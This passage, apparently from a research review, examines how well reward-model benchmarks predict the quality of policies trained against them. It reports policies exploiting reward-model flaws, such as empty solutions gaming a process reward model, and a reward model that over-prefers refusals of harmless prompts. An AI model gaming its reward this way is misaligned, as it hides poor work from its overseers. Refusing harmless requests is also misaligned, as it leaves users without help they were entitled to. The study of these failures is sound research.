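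Models trained on human step labels also have an advantage on ProcessBench, because its annotators could mark a missing condition or justification as an error, and these models can learn how strict people tend to be. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a very low F1 score for a process reward model trained on machine-made step labels, and concludes that human-style step annotations remain particularly important for this benchmark. Gadetsky and colleagues' unsupervised model did much better than that result would suggest, but still scored below a model trained on human step labels.

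### Models that judge their own family

If a language model decides which answers in a benchmark are right, the benchmark favours reward models trained on that model's judgements. *HelpSteer3-Preference* makes this criticism of the Chat Hard labels from GPT-4. The Factuality subset of RewardBench 2 could favour ICM in the same way if the base model is a Claude model, because every label had to match Claude 3.7 Sonnet's judgement. A human-supervised reward model built on Claude would share some of this advantage, but its training would also move it towards the human labellers' judgements.

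Reward models also tend to give higher scores to answers from language models in their own family. Malik and colleagues used reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen to score answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Each group ranked answers from its own family somewhat higher than the other groups did. This matters less in the comparisons by Wen and colleagues, where both reward models started from the same network, but it could matter when Fan and colleagues compare a reward model built on Qwen with Skywork models built on Llama.

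### Averages that hide opposite results

Two reward models can have almost the same average and behave very differently. Lambert and colleagues report these accuracies, in per cent, for two models on RewardBench's Safety section:

| Model | Whole section | Prompts it should refuse (XSTest) | Harmless prompts that sound dangerous (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 70B | 83.9 | 85.7 | 90.4 |
| StableLM 2 12B | 82.6 | 91.6 | 56.8 |

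StableLM often prefers a refusal when someone asks a harmless question. The section average barely reflects this because refusing is right on 490 of the 740 items. A model that always preferred the refusal would score 66%, well above chance. Such a simple rule is easy to predict, so an unsupervised reward model trained on its own labels might learn it, and the section average would then overstate the model's quality. Human-labelled comparisons that include needless refusals would teach the model to distinguish them from warranted ones.

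Chat Hard can mislead in the other direction. Of its 456 items, 319 come from sets designed to fool a judge, for example with a well-written answer to a slightly different question. The other 137 are more ordinary comparisons. A reward model that got 85% of the ordinary items and 35% of the adversarial ones right would score 50%, the same as random guessing. Real models show this pattern; Starling-RM-34B, for example, got 91% right on one ordinary set and 31% on one adversarial set.

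Most of Wen and colleagues' reward models scored near chance on Chat Hard. They may have been guessing, or they may have judged ordinary answers well but preferred answers designed to mislead. Separate scores for the six subsets of Chat Hard would show which.

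## Does a higher benchmark score produce a better trained model?

Developers use benchmark scores to choose a reward model without training a policy against every candidate. This works well for best-of-N sampling and much less well for reinforcement learning. Among reasonably good reward models, a higher score is a poor predictor of which one will train the better policy.

### RewardBench 2's own tests

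Malik and colleagues checked their benchmark, RewardBench 2, against both uses. For best-of-N, they used Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained on example answers, to generate 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, code, factual knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and chat. Each of 113 reward models then picked one answer per prompt. The average quality of a reward model's picks correlated at 0.87 with its RewardBench 2 score. The Factuality subset was the best single predictor, and the Math subset predicted results in mathematics and code especially well.

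The answers came from a fairly weak model, chosen because stronger models got so many answers right that the choice of reward model made little difference. The 0.87 therefore applies to policies whose answers vary a lot in quality.

The reinforcement learning experiments used PPO to train the same Tulu model against 17 reward models. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The two result columns below use different sets of tests, so only figures within a column are comparable.

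| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started from Tulu, with training prompts like those used in PPO | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Started from Tulu, with other training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

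The nine reward models in the first row differ by 19 points on the benchmark, but their policies differ by only 1.2. The best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score.

In the published scores, the correlation between RewardBench 2 and PPO results is 0.72 across all 17 reward models, but −0.72 without the three deliberately poor ones. The benchmark can thus identify a bad reward model, but a developer who used it here to choose among the good ones would have picked the wrong one.

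Each PPO figure also comes from the best checkpoint across runs with several settings. This hides any later decline, so the reward models may look more alike than they would in a single long run.

### When the reward model and the policy don't match

The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores produced some of the worst policies. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the network the reward models started from. One reward model that started from Tulu scored 67.9 on the benchmark, and the policy trained with it scored 60.4. Two that started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with the same preference data, learning rate and number of passes, scored 71.9 and 72.9, but their policies scored only 55.8 and 54.5. Tulu and Llama Instruct were both trained from the same Llama base model, so even a small difference between starting networks was enough to make the policies worse.

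The Llama-based reward models were the best at picking among 16 answers from this same Tulu model, so they could judge the starting policy's answers, at least on those tests. The problem may have arisen as training changed the answers, although PPO also used different prompts. A weaker KL penalty didn't close the gap, and the experiments don't establish the cause.

A mismatch in prompts hurt performance less. Reward models that started from Tulu but were trained only on the Skywork preference data produced policies that scored 1 to 4 points below those in the first row.

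RewardBench, RM-Bench and PPE were misleading in the same way. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good reinforcement learning. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

The mismatch does not always do so much harm. Fan and colleagues' web-trained reward model started from Qwen and still improved Llama policies in mathematics, so the size of the effect probably depends on the task and the algorithm.

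### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Reward models with similar scores can also lead to very different results. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative reward models, which write an explanation before choosing the better answer. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B had nearly the same accuracy on HelpSteer3 (74.7% and 74.1%), RewardBench 2 split into pairs (88.5% and 87.9%) and PPE's preference part (65.1% and 65.2%).

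The researchers then used Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B as reward models to train separate Qwen3-8B policies with the same setup. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of chat, science, code and instruction following, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

Their explanation is "spurious correctness", a right verdict reached for the wrong reason. In their example, a user says a presentation went terribly. One answer is sympathetic and has a bulleted list, and the other is clinical and tells the user to practise more. A reward model that scores the first answer higher because of the bullets gets the comparison right, but a policy trained against it may learn to write bullets instead of showing sympathy.

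To measure this, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write or compile a reference explanation for each comparison, then checked whether the reward model's explanation identified the same deciding factors. On HelpSteer3, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts failed this check, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. Across all comparisons, RRM-32B gave a correct verdict that passed the check only 30.6% of the time, and Qwen3-14B 44.5%.

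Their remedy, also called R-Align, trains a generative reward model by reinforcement learning and rewards it only if both its verdict and its explanation are right. An open model, GPT-OSS-120B, checks the explanations during training because Gemini would cost too much. The table compares three versions of Qwen3-14B as a reward model. The Qwen3-8B policy averaged 53.9 before training.

| Reward model | HelpSteer3 accuracy | Correct verdicts with wrong reasons | Policy's average after training |
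|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| Rewarded for the verdict only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

Training on verdicts alone made the reward model more accurate but made its reasons worse. In the 8-billion-parameter version, it raised RewardBench 2 accuracy from 82.7% to 89.2%, but the average score of the policy trained with it fell from 58.1 to 57.6. With R-Align, accuracy was 89.8% and the policy's average was 59.7.

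Across the reward models tested, apparently seven, ordinary accuracy correlated with the policy's average score at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. The share of comparisons that a reward model judged correctly for the right reason correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. The second result is promising, but two of the seven reward models were trained on nearly the same measure, and a correlation from seven points is imprecise.

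The original pair also differed in more than their reasons, since Qwen3-14B belongs to the same model series as the policy and RRM-32B doesn't. The mismatch that Malik and colleagues describe could therefore have contributed to the collapse. The comparison between R-Align and verdict-only training is stronger evidence because both versions start from the same network. Even in that comparison, the written explanation may not have determined the verdict. The measure also can't be applied directly to reward models that output only a number, such as those trained with the Bradley–Terry loss.

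### What other studies found

Frick and colleagues used nine popular reward models to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of answers without a separate reinforcement-learning loop. Each reward model scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, DPO used the top-scoring answer as the chosen one and another picked at random as the rejected one. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes on the resulting policies.

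Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the untrained model, though within the margin of error. The best led the untrained model by 38 rating points, which corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons. Accuracy on PPE's human preference data had a correlation of 0.77 with the final ratings, but with only nine policies, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the final ratings for these top models.

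A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the ratings better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak.

**Overoptimization as a test.** Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, measured how 14 reward models for mathematics behave under increasing pressure. They ran best-of-N with up to 1,024 answers and fitted one curve, g, to the reward model's own score and another, f, to the true quality of its picks. Their measure of overoptimization is

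γ = ∫ |f − g| / ∫ f

γ is 0 if the two curves coincide and 0.5 if the area between them is half the area under the true curve. Reward models with a lower γ gave better results in best-of-64 and PPO, but measuring γ took more than 500,000 runs of each reward model. The researchers therefore looked for a benchmark that would predict γ with less computation. The table shows r², the share of the variation in γ that each benchmark design explained for one policy.

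| Answers compared | r² |
|---|---|
| A human solution and one wrong solution from an unaligned GPT-4, as in RewardBench | 0.03 |
| One right and one wrong solution, each in three styles, as in RM-Bench | 0.41 |
| One right solution and nine wrong ones from various models | 0.94 |
| Three right and three wrong solutions from various models | 0.94 |

In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the source of an answer makes it too easy to guess which one is correct. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens, while GPT-4o's step-by-step rewrites of them averaged 407. Restyling one solution three times added little variety. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* also recommends comparing one right solution with many wrong ones. Similarly, the slides for *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) recommend using a fixed budget for more answers per prompt rather than more prompts.

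Even γ is an imperfect target. Kim and colleagues found that a benchmark design with an r² near 0.9 for γ explained only 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another design explained more than 83%. The designs that best predicted best-of-N behaviour were not the best predictors of reinforcement learning results.

Shang and colleagues trained four small policies against each of 13 reward models, with three runs per combination. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement never exceeded 0.4, and it was negative for some policies. The correlation was this low even though they measured accuracy on the training prompts and used the same ground truth, ArmoRM, to measure both accuracy and improvement.

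They also tried a "harm-aware" accuracy, which doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if every rejected answer still scores below the policy's average. Training rarely makes such answers more probable, so ranking them wrongly should do little damage. This measure usually predicted the results better, but its correlations with them also stayed below 0.4.

**Judges that reason.** *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained Qwen3 judges of several sizes for creative writing. The judges chose the better of two stories, either directly or after writing out their reasoning. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size. But when policies were trained against the judges with online DPO, which keeps collecting new pairs from the current policy, the direct judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons.

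The gap between accuracy and usefulness was especially large for the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. Training raised its accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%. The policy trained against the more accurate judge peaked at a rating of 803 but fell to 501 by step 460. At that step, the policy trained against the original judge was at 542. A developer who stopped training at the peak would still have preferred the more accurate judge.

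These ratings may favour the policies trained with direct judges, because the 32-billion-parameter judge that gave them also answers without reasoning, and the direct judges learned from its labels by the same method used to train it. A smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive overall. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges*, reasoning judges produced the better policies, so neither result should be taken as a general rule.

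### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Reward models | Use | Who or what judged the results | Link with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Seven standard tests | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Nine standard tests | 0.72, or −0.72 without the poor models |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Human votes | 0.77 on human preferences, negative on RewardBench |
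| Shang and colleagues | 13 | RLOO | ArmoRM | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |
| Lai and colleagues | About 7 | Reinforcement learning | Eight standard tests | 0.22 to 0.38 |

Much of the difference comes from how the reward model is used. In best-of-16, it ranks a few answers from a fixed policy, which is similar to ranking answers on a benchmark. Frick and colleagues also used answers from the starting policy for DPO. In PPO and RLOO, the policy changes in response to the scores, so the reward model has to score answers that didn't exist when training began.

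The range of quality among the reward models matters just as much. A sample that includes very poor ones will almost always show a positive link between benchmark score and the quality of the trained model. Lai and colleagues' reward models all scored between about 73% and 76% on HelpSteer3, and other factors in training can easily hide the effect of such small differences. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports similarly mixed results. It found a weak positive link overall, but reward models of similar accuracy produced different policies.

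A benchmark score can also predict a trained model's rating because both depend on the same group of judges. Frick and colleagues' best predictor was agreement with votes from Chatbot Arena, and votes from the same site ranked the policies. Adjusting the final ratings for style slightly weakened that link but didn't change the link with correctness, so part of what the benchmark predicted was probably a shared preference for certain styles.

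### What accuracy leaves out

The answers in a benchmark differ from the ones a policy learns to write. For example, no ordinary benchmark would include the empty solutions that exploited a process reward model. The reward model's accuracy on the starting policy's answers is more relevant, but the policy's answers soon change during training.

Accuracy also ignores the size of the gaps between scores, and therefore reward variance. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) used score gaps to measure how confident RewardBench 2's reward models were, then compared that confidence with how often they were right. More accurate models tended to be better calibrated, though not always.

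Rare mistakes also matter more under strong optimization. Suppose a reward model scores all of a policy's answers equally except for one bad kind, which makes up 0.1% of answers and scores half a point higher. About 0.2% of random pairs would contain a bad answer, so the flaw would barely affect a benchmark score. Best-of-16 sampling would pick a bad answer 1.6% of the time, but best-of-1,024 would pick one 64% of the time. Under reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of β = 0.05, the optimal policy for this reward would give a bad answer 96% of the time, because the half-point lead multiplies the odds of a bad answer by e^10, or about 22,000.

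Such flaws can be ordinary. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Correcting mistakes among the highest-scoring answers should therefore help most. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) did this for rubrics, or written scoring criteria, by refining them with pairs of excellent and varied answers. Policies trained on the original rubrics peaked early and declined quickly, while those trained on the refined rubrics held their gains for much longer.

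### How to read a claim that the two kinds match

Suppose a paper reports that an unsupervised reward model matches a human-supervised one. These checks show how much the claim supports:

1. **Find out what matched.** Equal benchmark accuracy is decent evidence for best-of-N with a small N and a similar policy. For reinforcement learning, it mainly suggests that neither reward model is very poor.
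2. **Check that only the labels differ.** Both reward models should start from the same network and use the same prompts and number of pairs. In Malik and colleagues' experiment, changing the starting network cost about five points, far more than the differences among the nine well-matched reward models. Both should also have the same relationship to the policy.
3. **Look for tests on the policy's own answers.** These should include answers from late in training, with people or a reliable checker deciding which are good. A sample of the highest-scoring answers is especially useful because that is where exploitation shows up.
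4. **Compare the scales.** The paper should put both reward models' scores on a common scale or tune the KL penalty separately for each.
5. **Ask for the whole training curve.** The best checkpoint shows what a developer could get by stopping at the right moment, and the last one shows whether the gain survived. Raychev and colleagues' two versions of the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge change places depending on which is used.
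6. **Identify the judge.** A judge that shares labels, a training method or a model family with one of the reward models may favour its policy. Agreement between two unrelated judges is much stronger evidence.
7. **Ask whether the test could have shown a difference.** Reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.7 on RewardBench 2 trained nearly equal policies, so a tie in a similar setup wouldn't show that two sets of labels are equally good. The paper should include a deliberately worse reward model, to show how far quality falls, and repeat each run with different random seeds. If the worse reward model also ties, the comparison can't distinguish between the other two.
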